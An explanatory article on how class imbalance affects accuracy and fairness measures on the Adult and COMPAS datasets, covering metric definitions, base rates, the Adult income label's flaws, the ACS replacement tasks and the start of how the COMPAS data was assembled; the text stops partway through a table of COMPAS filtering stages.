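# Class imbalance and its effect on accuracy and fairness results on the Adult and COMPAS datasets

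## The question, the label counts and the measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. It may approve fewer women than men, or make more mistakes about one race than another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness develop methods to reduce such disparities and test these methods on a small number of public datasets. Two of the most popular are Adult, used to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and COMPAS, used to predict whether a criminal defendant will be rearrested within two years.

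Making a classifier fairer often makes it less accurate, and in some experiments the loss is larger on Adult than on COMPAS. One proposed reason is *class imbalance*, which means that a dataset has many more examples of one label than of the other. About a quarter of the people in Adult have the positive label, compared with about half in COMPAS, and Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, suggested that this difference might explain the uneven losses in their own experiments. Whether class imbalance causes the loss is hard to settle, because several of the usual scores change with the mix of labels even when the classifier's behaviour towards each label stays the same.

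### The label counts

Both datasets exist in several versions. The counts below come from Kobayashi and Nakao, who dropped rows with unknown values, as is common. In both datasets, the positive label is the *favourable* one, meaning the outcome that benefits the person.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 6,167 |
| Positive label | income over $50,000 | no reoffence |
| Positives | 11,208 | 3,358 |
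| Negatives | 34,014 | 2,809 |
| Share of positives | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy of always predicting the commoner label | 75.2% | 54.5% |

A dataset's *overall base rate*, written π, is the share of all people in it who carry the positive label. It varies slightly with how the data is cleaned. The *uci census codebook*, a copy of Adult's original documentation, gives π as 24.78 percent without the incomplete rows and 23.93 percent with them. For COMPAS, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, keep 6,172 defendants and report 1 positive for every 1.20 negatives. Positives are the majority in the table because it covers nearly the same people but counts no rearrest as the positive label, while Le Quy and colleagues count rearrest as positive.

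The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that ignores its inputs and always predicts the more common label. Predicting a low income for everyone is correct for 75.2 percent of the people in Adult, while predicting "no reoffence" for everyone is correct for only 54.5 percent of the defendants in COMPAS. An accuracy of 65 percent on COMPAS is therefore a slightly larger improvement over the baseline (10.5 points) than 85 percent on Adult (9.8 points). The baselines also set a practical lower limit on accuracy. Even if a fairness method made a classifier useless by causing it to predict a low income for everyone, its accuracy on Adult would still be 75.2 percent.

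### The confusion matrix and three scores

All the measures defined below come from four counts, which make up the *confusion matrix*. Among people with the positive label, true positives (TP) are those the classifier predicts to be positive, and false negatives (FN) are those it predicts to be negative. Among people with the negative label, false positives (FP) are those it predicts to be positive, and true negatives (TN) are those it predicts to be negative. Comparing groups requires a separate matrix for each.

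Suppose a lender uses a classifier on 200 applicants, 120 from group A and 80 from group B. A positive label means the applicant would repay, and a positive prediction means the applicant gets the loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP: would repay, gets the loan | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| FN: would repay, no loan | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| FP: would default, gets the loan | 12 | 6 | 18 |
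| TN: would default, no loan | 48 | 54 | 102 |
| People | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Eighty of the 200 would repay, so π is 0.40, and refusing everybody would be right 60 percent of the time.

*Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Here it is 162/200, or 0.81. The same number has a more revealing form. Let the *true positive rate* (TPR) be the share of actual positives that the classifier gets right, TP / (TP + FN), and the *true negative rate* (TNR) the share of actual negatives that it gets right, TN / (TN + FP). Then, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it,

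accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels. In the example, TPR is 60/80 = 0.75 and TNR is 102/120 = 0.85, so accuracy is again 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.81.

Because Adult and COMPAS have different class ratios, a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90 on both has an accuracy of 87.5 percent on Adult and 84.6 percent on COMPAS. If a fairness method then lowers the TPR by 10 points and leaves the TNR unchanged, accuracy drops by 2.5 points on Adult and 5.4 on COMPAS. If it lowers the TNR by 10 points instead, accuracy drops by 7.5 points on Adult and 4.6 on COMPAS. Which dataset shows the larger loss in plain accuracy therefore depends on the kind of error the method adds as well as on the class ratio.

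*Balanced accuracy* gives the two rates equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The lender's balanced accuracy is 0.80. A model that always predicts the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on both Adult and COMPAS, because it gets every case with that label right and every other case wrong. Baygin and colleagues show how much accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ, using a test set of 10,000 cases of which 1 percent are positive. A rule that never predicts the positive label has an accuracy of 0.990 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has a lower accuracy, 0.949, but a higher balanced accuracy, 0.875.

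Plain accuracy estimates the chance that a prediction on this dataset is correct, which is often what a user wants to know. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that accuracy therefore depends on the dataset's label shares.

The third common score, *F1*, combines the true positive rate with *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). It is their harmonic mean, which works out as

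F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

or 120/158 = 0.76 for the lender. True negatives do not appear in the formula. Baygin and colleagues raised their number from 0 to 10,000 in one example, with the other three counts fixed, and F1 stayed at 0.900 throughout. F1 does depend on the mix of labels, though, and strongly. At a fixed TPR of 0.80 and TNR of 0.90 it fell from 0.842 to 0.016 as the share of positives went from one half to one in a thousand.

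Balanced accuracy, which Kobayashi and Nakao also reported, does not remove every influence of class imbalance. *Restoring balance* (2024) separates an explicit influence, which comes from the make-up of the test set and enters through the metric's formula, from an implicit one, which comes from training. A learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce errors on the training examples, so when most examples carry one label, that label has the most influence on the parameters. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, describe how the resulting classifier can favour the majority label. Balanced accuracy removes the explicit influence, but if training on imbalanced data has lowered the TPR, balanced accuracy will be lower too.

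### Measures of disparity

The fairness measures compare the same rates between groups. All the gaps below are group A minus group B.

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the positive prediction, and the *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

demographic parity gap = (TP + FP) / n for group A − (TP + FP) / n for group B

where n is the number of people in the group. The lender approves 60 of 120 applicants from A and 18 of 80 from B, which gives 0.500 − 0.225 = 0.275. Many papers call this quantity the statistical parity difference. It takes no account of who would in fact repay.

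The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference in true positive rates:

equal opportunity gap = TPR for group A − TPR for group B

Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 48 of 60 from A and 12 of 20 from B, so the gap in true positive rates is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as a weaker form of *equalized odds*, which requires both equal true positive rates and equal *false positive rates* (FPR = FP / (FP + TN)). The lender wrongly approves 12 of the 60 would-be defaulters in A and 6 of the 60 in B, so the FPR gap is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The classifier therefore fails both requirements of equalized odds.

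Papers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways, which matters when comparing their results. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute values, giving 0.30 for the lender. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for fairness research, averages the signed differences, giving 0.15. With the average, a classifier gets a perfect score of zero if one group's TPR is 10 points higher than the other's and its FPR is 10 points lower, even though the classifier violates both halves of the requirement.

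*Predictive parity* requires equal precision across groups:

TP / (TP + FP) for group A = TP / (TP + FP) for group B

The lender approves 60 applicants from A, of whom 48 would repay (0.80), and 18 from B, of whom 12 would repay (0.67), a gap of 0.13. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, stated the criterion for COMPAS risk scores: defendants rated high-risk should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

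A perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it can violate demographic parity. In the example, half of group A would repay but only a quarter of group B, so a lender with perfect foresight would approve people at those rates. Its demographic parity gap would be 0.25 and its equal opportunity gap would be zero. One of the main objections Hardt and colleagues raise to demographic parity is that it rules out perfect prediction whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

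### The overall base rate, the base-rate gap and the group ratio

That last example turned on a quantity that is easy to mistake for class imbalance. The *group base rate* is the share of one group that carries the positive label, and the *base-rate gap* is the difference between two groups' base rates. The *group ratio* is the share of the dataset that belongs to a given group, whatever the labels. If r is the group ratio of B, the quantities obey

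π = (1 − r) × base rate of A + r × base rate of B

One can still change π, the base-rate gap or the group ratio while holding the other two fixed. Each of the lower three rows in this table differs from the top row in only one of these quantities. All four datasets have 100 people.

| Dataset | Positives in A | Positives in B | π | Base-rate gap | Group ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
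| Fewer positives | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| No gap | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | **0.00** | 0.50 |
| Smaller group B | 45 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.25** |

Only the "fewer positives" dataset has class imbalance. The dataset with a smaller group B has a minority group but balanced labels, and the starting point has balanced labels despite a large gap between the groups. These properties can vary independently, except that the gap cannot be large when positives are very rare. With two groups of equal size and π at 0.10, the gap can be at most 0.20, because at that point B has no positives.

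The literature does not always separate class imbalance from group imbalance. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) distinguish π, which they call the imbalance ratio, from the group ratio. Dablain and colleagues treat unequal classes and unequal groups as "two sides of the same coin", arguing that groups with a history of disadvantage tend to be rare in the data. That may be true of many datasets, but it does not fit COMPAS well, since its labels are nearly balanced and only 19 percent of the people in it are women.

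Adult and COMPAS differ in all of these respects. Studies typically compare men with women in Adult and racial groups in COMPAS. Women make up 32 percent of Adult. In the training portion that *AI Fairness 360* uses as an example, their base rate is about 20 points below men's. Chouldechova's COMPAS sample, which includes only black and white defendants, is 60 percent black. The reoffending rates in it are 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, a gap of 12 points. Adult also has seven times as many people. If a method loses more accuracy on Adult, any of these differences could be responsible, so the comparison alone cannot show that π is the cause.

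### Where mitigation acts

*Fairness mitigation* can change the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards. Reweighing, for example, changes the data by giving each training example a weight according to its group and label, so that the weighted groups have equal base rates. In the starting dataset above, the 35 positives in A would each count for 25/35 and the 15 positives in B for 25/15, which removes the base-rate gap and leaves π at 0.50. Methods that act on training change what the algorithm optimises. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model, which learns to predict the *protected attribute* (the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared) from the classifier's output, while the classifier learns to make that prediction fail. Other methods correct the predictions of a finished classifier. Hardt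 and colleagues do this by choosing a different score threshold for each group, with some random decisions where equalized odds requires them. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 work on the data, 212 on training and 56 on predictions; some do more than one.

The *accuracy loss* from mitigation is the fall in accuracy, or in another named score, that comes with it. Its size depends on the score. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for group B and approves four more people who would repay and eight more who would default. B's TPR rises to 16/20, equal to A's, which closes the equal opportunity gap. Accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.79. Balanced accuracy falls less than half as much, from 0.800 to 0.792, because the extra errors are all on defaulters, the more common label, and the extra correct decisions are all on repayers,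 the rarer one.

### Swapping the positive label

Nothing in the mathematics determines which label is positive. For Adult the convention is settled: high income. For COMPAS it is not. Kobayashi and Nakao and *AI Fairness 360* use the favourable outcome, no reoffence, whereas Chouldechova and Le Quy and colleagues use reoffending or rearrest. Swapping the labels exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, with these results for the lender:

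| Measure | Positive = would repay | Positive = would default |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate π | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Base-rate gap | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.275 | −0.275 |
| Equal opportunity gap (TPR) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| FPR gap | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Precision gap | 0.13 | −0.07 |

Swapping the positive and negative labels doesn't change the group ratio, accuracy or balanced accuracy. It does change F1, and the change can be much larger than here. In a table from Baygin and colleagues with 5 percent positives, F1 rises from 0.727 to 0.984 while accuracy remains at 0.970. The demographic parity gap changes sign but keeps its size because it is a difference. Some papers instead divide the lower selection rate by the higher one, and the swap changes this ratio from 0.45 to 0.65 for the lender.

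A classifier that meets equalized odds under one coding of the labels also meets it under the other, because reversing the labels only swaps its two conditions. The equal opportunity gap, however, applies to different people when the labels are reversed. Hardt and colleagues intended the positive label to be the "advantaged" outcome, so that the measure concerns people who deserve a good decision. If no reoffence is the positive label on COMPAS, the gap compares how often the classifier is right about black and white defendants who do not reoffend. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data, found its best-known disparity among these defendants. Chouldechova reports that the risk scores flagged black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. If rearrest is the positive label, that disparity is an FPR gap, and a paper that reports only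 the equal opportunity gap leaves it out and compares defendants who did reoffend.

Predictive parity also depends on which label is positive. Chouldechova finds that the COMPAS scores roughly satisfy it for high-risk cutoffs of 4 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10. That result treats reoffence as the positive label, so it concerns defendants marked as high-risk. If no reoffence is the positive label, predictive parity concerns defendants marked as low-risk, and one result does not imply the other. Swapping the labels hardly affects the class ratio on COMPAS, where π goes from 54.5 to 45.5 percent.

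## The Adult dataset: its origin, its income threshold and its limitations

Adult was first used to test ordinary classifiers and had no connection to fairness. Barry Becker extracted it from a 1994 US census survey. In 1996 he and Ronny Kohavi, both of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. Kohavi used it that year to test NBTree, a cross between a decision tree and a simple probabilistic classifier called naive Bayes. NBTree misclassified 14.1 percent of the test cases, according to the original documentation, which is reproduced in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. The standard decision-tree program C4.5 misclassified 15.5 percent and a nearest-neighbour classifier 21.4 percent. Accuracy has hardly improved since. A classifier in a 2021 experiment on a close reconstruction of the data, described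 below, was right in 86.4 percent of cases, compared with 85.9 percent for NBTree.

Fairness researchers began using Adult in 2009, when Calders and colleagues chose it partly because it records sex and race. Zemel and colleagues made the dataset better known in 2013 with *learning fair representations* (LFR), a method that re-encodes data so that classifiers trained on the new version come closer to demographic parity. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces this history and counts more than 300 fairness papers that use the dataset.

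### Who is in the data

The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure employment. The survey covered more than 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the data that fairness researchers use. The Census Bureau designed the sample to represent the whole country and sent trained interviewers to collect the answers, so the data was gathered with a care that few machine learning datasets receive.

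Becker then kept only the records that met four conditions listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996): an age above 16, an adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1, and at least one hour of work a week. These conditions were meant to remove unreliable records, but they also remove everybody without paid work. Adult's overall base rate π of 24 percent is therefore the share of high earners among working people, and a different filter would have produced a different class ratio.

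The related Census-Income (KDD) dataset gives an idea of how much the filter changes Adult's class balance. Kohavi and Terran Lane donated it in 2000. It uses the same $50,000 threshold and draws on the 1994 and 1995 surveys, with 299,285 rows, about three times as many per survey year as Adult. Le Quy and colleagues report 15.3 negatives for every positive, so π, the share of positives, is about 6 percent. The two datasets also measure income differently, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

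Adult has 14 features for each of its 48,842 people: age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours, native country and *fnlwgt*. The last is a weight that Census Bureau statisticians used to make estimates for the whole population from the sample. It does not describe the person, and Le Quy and colleagues discard it, as many others do. Without the weights, percentages calculated from Adult describe the sample and only approximate those for the country.

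The dataset has 3,620 rows (7.4 percent) with missing values for occupation (2,809 rows), type of employer (2,799) or native country (857). Dropping these rows, the usual cleaning step, raises π from 23.9 to 24.8 percent, which implies that only about 13 percent of the people in them have a high income.

Men outnumber women two to one. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives the racial shares as 85.4 percent white, 9.6 percent black, 3.2 percent Asian or Pacific Islander, 1.0 percent American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.8 percent other. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a paper about misleading comparisons in database queries, cites base rates of 30 percent for men and 11 percent for women. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) puts the rate below 13 percent for people recorded as black, American Indian or other, and at about 30 percent for white and Asian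 people. The figure for white and Asian people is too high for the full dataset. With π at 23.9 percent, it must be about 25 percent, as in the table.

| Group | Share of people | Group base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.9% | 30% |
| Women | 33.1% | 11% |
| White or Asian | 88.6% | about 25% |
| Black, American Indian or other | 11.4% | under 13% |

The base-rate gap is therefore about 19 points by sex and 13 points by race, and the smaller group makes up a third of the data in the sex comparison and a ninth in the race comparison. Switching from one comparison to the other on Adult changes the gap and the group ratio but keeps π fixed. If a method reduces accuracy more in one comparison than in the other, class imbalance cannot be the reason.

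Combining race and sex leaves some small groups. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), white men make up 59.8 percent of the cleaned data, white women 26.3 percent, non-white men 7.8 percent and non-white women 6.2 percent. The last group has about 2,800 members. If 11 percent of them earn over $50,000, as among women generally, only about 300 have the positive label, and perhaps 100 of those would be in a test set. Changing the prediction for one of those 100 people would move the group's true positive rate by one percentage point.

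### Whose income the label measures

Most papers describe Adult's label as whether a person earns more than $50,000, which may be wrong for married people. The documentation for a sister dataset, UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000), states that its label came from total personal income, whereas Adult's came from *adjusted gross income*. Adjusted gross income is income after certain tax deductions, and a married couple who file a joint return report one figure for both of them.

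The interviewers did not ask for adjusted gross income. IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data, explains that the Census Bureau estimated it, along with capital gains and losses, using a model that simulates tax returns. According to the IPUMS CPS entry for *UH_AGI_A1*, which covers the survey files from 1992 to 2010, each person's value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. A woman with a small part-time wage could therefore count as a high earner because of her husband's salary.

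*Bias in OLAP Queries* found the problem while trying to explain the gap between the shares of men and women with a high income. The gap shrinks from 19 points to about 2 (25 percent for men and 23 percent for women) after adjusting for marital status, education and other attributes. Marital status accounts for most of the change, because the data contains more married men than married women, and married people have a high income far more often. The paper concludes that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination", though it adds that the data does not meet the assumptions for causal conclusions. D-BIAS (2022), a paper on a tool for finding and removing bias, also finds that most men in its sample of 3,000 people from Adult are married and most women are single, and treats this as a sign of sampling bias. The filter on working hours probably contributes to this imbalance,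 since it removes spouses without paid work, who were more often wives.

This defect matters less for testing a fairness method than for studying pay, because a method that equalises selection rates performs the same calculation whether the gap comes from wages or from tax returns. But the defect undermines any claim that a method tested on Adult has corrected discrimination against women.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists further defects. People tend to under-report income in household surveys, the Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to protect privacy, and the racial categories are out of date. The review also calls the prediction task contrived, because few institutions need to guess a person's income from their age and marital status. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that the predictions could be used to judge loan applicants' credit risk, although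 lenders can usually ask applicants for proof of income.

### Reconstructing the data

Adult records only whether a person's income is above $50,000, so researchers cannot use it to test how a different threshold would change their results. Ding and colleagues recovered the income amounts from census files. Finding the right files was difficult because the documentation named only a "1994 Census database", and the Census Bureau publishes several. A hint in the notes to a related dataset led them to the Current Population Survey.

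The 1994 file has more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the label). For each column, the researchers picked candidates by keyword and translated their codes into Adult's. They accepted a candidate only if every row of Adult had an exact match in the census data on that variable and all those already accepted. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns. Native country matched after they recoded Russia and Guyana as unknown. They never found an exact match for the weight *fnlwgt*, so they could not apply Becker's condition on it, and their version, which they call IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult's 48,842.

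In the reconstructed data the $50,000 threshold turns out to be high. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. Fifty thousand dollars was the 76th percentile, meaning that 76 percent of people had that much or less. Among black people it was the 88th percentile and among women the 89th. (Ding and colleagues call this individual income, and do not discuss the possibility that it includes a spouse's.)

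Classifiers tested on Adult are more accurate for disadvantaged groups, although on other datasets they are often less accurate for such groups. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the chance of a high income, was right for 85 percent of all people, 91.4 percent of black people and 92.7 percent of women. Much of this difference comes from the small share of high earners in both groups. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right for about 88 percent of black people and 89 percent of women, so the model improves on that guess by less than 4 percentage points for either group, compared with 9 points for the whole dataset.

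### Moving the threshold

Because they had income amounts, Ding and colleagues could relabel the same people using different thresholds. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold, they trained a new classifier on 32,094 people and tested it on 13,755, measuring its accuracy and the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps between men and women. The classifier was a set of gradient boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

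They then applied three mitigation methods, all aimed at demographic parity. LFR changed the data before training. ExpGrad changed the training itself by training a series of classifiers on reweighted data and mixing them so that the mixture roughly met the fairness requirement. The third method, from Hardt and colleagues, corrected the finished predictions with group-specific thresholds.

Accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the income threshold, even before any mitigation. Reaching demographic parity also reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. The paper plots these losses but gives no figures for them in the text. Results were similar in a second version of the experiment, in which ExpGrad and the score correction targeted equal opportunity.

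When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap rose steadily with the income threshold. At the highest thresholds, so few people had the positive label that the confidence intervals around this gap became very wide, making it hard to compare the methods on equal opportunity. These wide intervals do come from the scarcity of positives, though a larger dataset with the same π would have narrower ones.

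A threshold of $25,000 is close to the median income, so the labels are nearly balanced. At $50,000, about a quarter are positive. Kobayashi and Nakao suggested that mitigation reduces accuracy more when labels are imbalanced, but here the loss was larger with the more balanced labels, so their suggestion cannot be a general rule for plain accuracy.

If mitigation reduces accuracy more at a threshold that balances the classes, balance is not necessarily the cause, because moving the threshold also changes at least two other things, the base-rate gap and the difficulty of the task. The gap between men and women is small at very low thresholds, where nearly everyone has the positive label, and at very high ones, where hardly anyone does, but it is larger somewhere in between. With a wider gap, a method generally has to change more correct predictions to equalize selection rates. The difficulty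 of the task can change because different features may matter at different thresholds. Whether someone earns above $25,000 may depend mostly on working full time, while earning above $50,000 may depend more on degrees and occupations, and the features need not predict both equally well.

The class ratio itself may also affect how much accuracy a method loses by enforcing demographic parity. Predicting a low income for everyone satisfies demographic parity, because men and women then have the same selection rate, zero. With the threshold at $50,000, the boosted trees were right for 86.4 percent of people, only about 10 points more than this constant prediction, so a method need not lose more than about 10 points to satisfy parity. With a threshold near the median income, the constant prediction is right for only about 50 percent of people, so the loss can be larger.

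The researchers tuned LFR at the $50,000 threshold and used the same settings at all the others, so it may have done worse at the others partly because it wasn't tuned for them. ExpGrad ran with its default settings.

The experiment does show that Adult's class ratio depends on the choice of income threshold. If Kohavi and Becker had chosen $26,000, the same people with the same incomes would have formed a balanced dataset. But changing the threshold also changes the gap between groups. To isolate the ratio's effect, a researcher has to vary it while holding that gap constant, for example by resampling rows.

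### The replacement datasets

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets to supplement or replace Adult, using the American Community Survey (ACS). The survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, which are legally required to respond. The software package *folktables* turns the public responses into five prediction tasks, each available for all fifty states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018.

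ACSIncome is the direct successor to Adult. It covers people over 16 who work at least an hour a week and have an income of at least $100, and the task is to predict whether they make more than $50,000. The label is based on total personal income, which avoids the problem with joint tax returns. The other four tasks are to predict whether a person with a low income has public health insurance (ACSPublicCoverage), whether a young adult still lives at last year's address (ACSMobility), whether a person has a job (ACSEmployment), and whether a worker travels more than 20 minutes to work (ACSTravelTime). The table gives the size of each task in 2018 and the accuracy of three classifiers with standard settings.

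| Task | People | Always the commoner label | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

The first column of percentages also measures class imbalance. In ACSIncome, 36.9 percent of people have incomes above $50,000, compared with 24 percent in Adult, largely because the threshold stayed the same while wages and prices rose for 24 years. The researchers deliberately adjusted the class ratio in two other tasks. They restricted ACSMobility to young adults, who move more often, because more than 90 percent of the population stays at the same address from one year to the next. For ACSTravelTime, they chose a threshold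 of 20 minutes because it was the median travel time.

The table also shows that tasks with similar class ratios can differ in difficulty. ACSEmployment and ACSTravelTime have almost the same class ratio, but boosted trees beat the constant guess by nearly 22 points on ACSEmployment and by less than 9 on ACSTravelTime. ACSMobility is about as imbalanced as Adult, but the trees gain only 2 points on it, compared with roughly 10 on Adult.

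The copy that the fairness toolkit Fairlearn distributes, described in Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, gives each person's income in dollars and lets users choose the threshold. This is the most useful change for anyone interested in thresholds.

### Results across states and years

ACSIncome defines the same task for all fifty states, which allows a test that Adult did not. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees separately for each state and applied the same three methods, this time to close the demographic parity gap between white and black people. Correcting the finished predictions lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. LFR reduced the gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. The features, income threshold and methods were the same throughout, so a method's accuracy loss on one dataset means little by itself. The states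 differ in π, the base-rate gap and the share of black residents, and Ding and colleagues do not try to separate these influences.

When a classifier was trained in one state and tested in another, its accuracy and demographic parity gap could each rise or fall unpredictably. A classifier that met demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, while their demographic parity gaps stayed almost constant, with or without mitigation.

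Results also depend on whether one applies a method to the whole country or to each state. The next table compares the two, using tuned boosted trees that do slightly better than those above. The gap is the selection rate of white people minus that of black people.

| | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
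| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Corrected predictions | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

At the national level, LFR lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and reduced the gap by only 1.1 points. Correcting the predictions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and removed nearly all of the gap. The choice of method matters at least as much here as anything about the data, since π is identical in the two rows.

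The disparity in error rates was larger on ACSIncome than on IPUMS Adult, even though ACSIncome has more balanced labels and over thirty times as many people. On IPUMS Adult, boosted trees correctly identified 58.0 percent of white high earners and 46.5 percent of black high earners, an equal opportunity gap of 11.5 points. On ACSIncome, the rates were 66.5 and 51.7 percent, a gap of 14.8 points. Both true positive rates were higher on ACSIncome, while overall accuracy was lower (80.8 percent, compared with 86.4 percent), as one would expect when the positive label is more common. But the datasets also differ in their features, definition of income and date, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change is due to π.

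### Limits of the replacement

The ACS tasks fix several of Adult's defects but keep others. Predicting income from 2018 data is no more useful than predicting it from 1994 data, and $50,000 is still an arbitrary threshold unless the user changes it. All the data is from the United States. Some states have few residents from some groups, which makes rates for those groups unreliable. The ready-made tasks stop at 2018, although IPUMS USA already offers the survey's responses for 2024.

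Ding and colleagues intend their prediction tasks for comparing algorithms, and warn that studying inequality itself is a different undertaking. Their work also does not change the hundreds of earlier results on accuracy and fairness that use Adult with its $50,000 threshold. Testing a different threshold in those experiments would require running them again.

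## The COMPAS dataset: its origin, its label and its limitations

The class ratio in Adult comes from an income threshold, while the ratio in COMPAS comes from a rule about the minimum period a defendant's record had to cover. The journalists who compiled the COMPAS data mistakenly applied this rule to only one of the two labels. If they had applied it to both, about 36 percent of the defendants would have the rearrest label instead of 45 percent.

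### The risk score and the investigation

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe, now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter jail answer a questionnaire, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The formula is secret. The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) tries to infer parts of the formula from public records and concludes that the scores may often be miscomputed.

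ProPublica set out to test whether COMPAS was biased against any group. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains that ProPublica chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses the score to decide whether to release or detain a defendant. It then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and added jail and prison records.

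ProPublica matched people across these sources by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates led to some false matches, which made up 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. A false match can give a defendant somebody else's criminal history or label.

ProPublica labelled a defendant a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the COMPAS assessment. It did not count traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, or charges for crimes that predated the assessment. It took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives it as the period the score is meant to cover.

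ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had such a score. Among those with a new arrest, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score.

### A new task for the same records

ProPublica released its data and most of its code in May 2016, after using the data to audit existing COMPAS predictions. Fairness researchers usually use the data to train a new classifier that predicts rearrest within two years from features such as age, sex, the number of prior offences and the degree of the current charge, and then try to make that classifier fairer. This task does not require the COMPAS score.

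A classifier trained this way differs from Northpointe's tool. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes, citing the company, that the data lack several of the risk factors COMPAS uses. If a mitigation method lowers accuracy by 3 points on this dataset, that result applies to the new classifier, and the loss for Northpointe's software could be larger or smaller.

### The filters and the base rates

Between the sheriff's list and the usual benchmark, two thirds of the people drop out.

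| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Assessed with COMPAS in 2013 or 2014 | 18,610 |
| Assessed before trial | 11,757 |
| Without 756 unexplained omissions and people with no case record | 10,331 |
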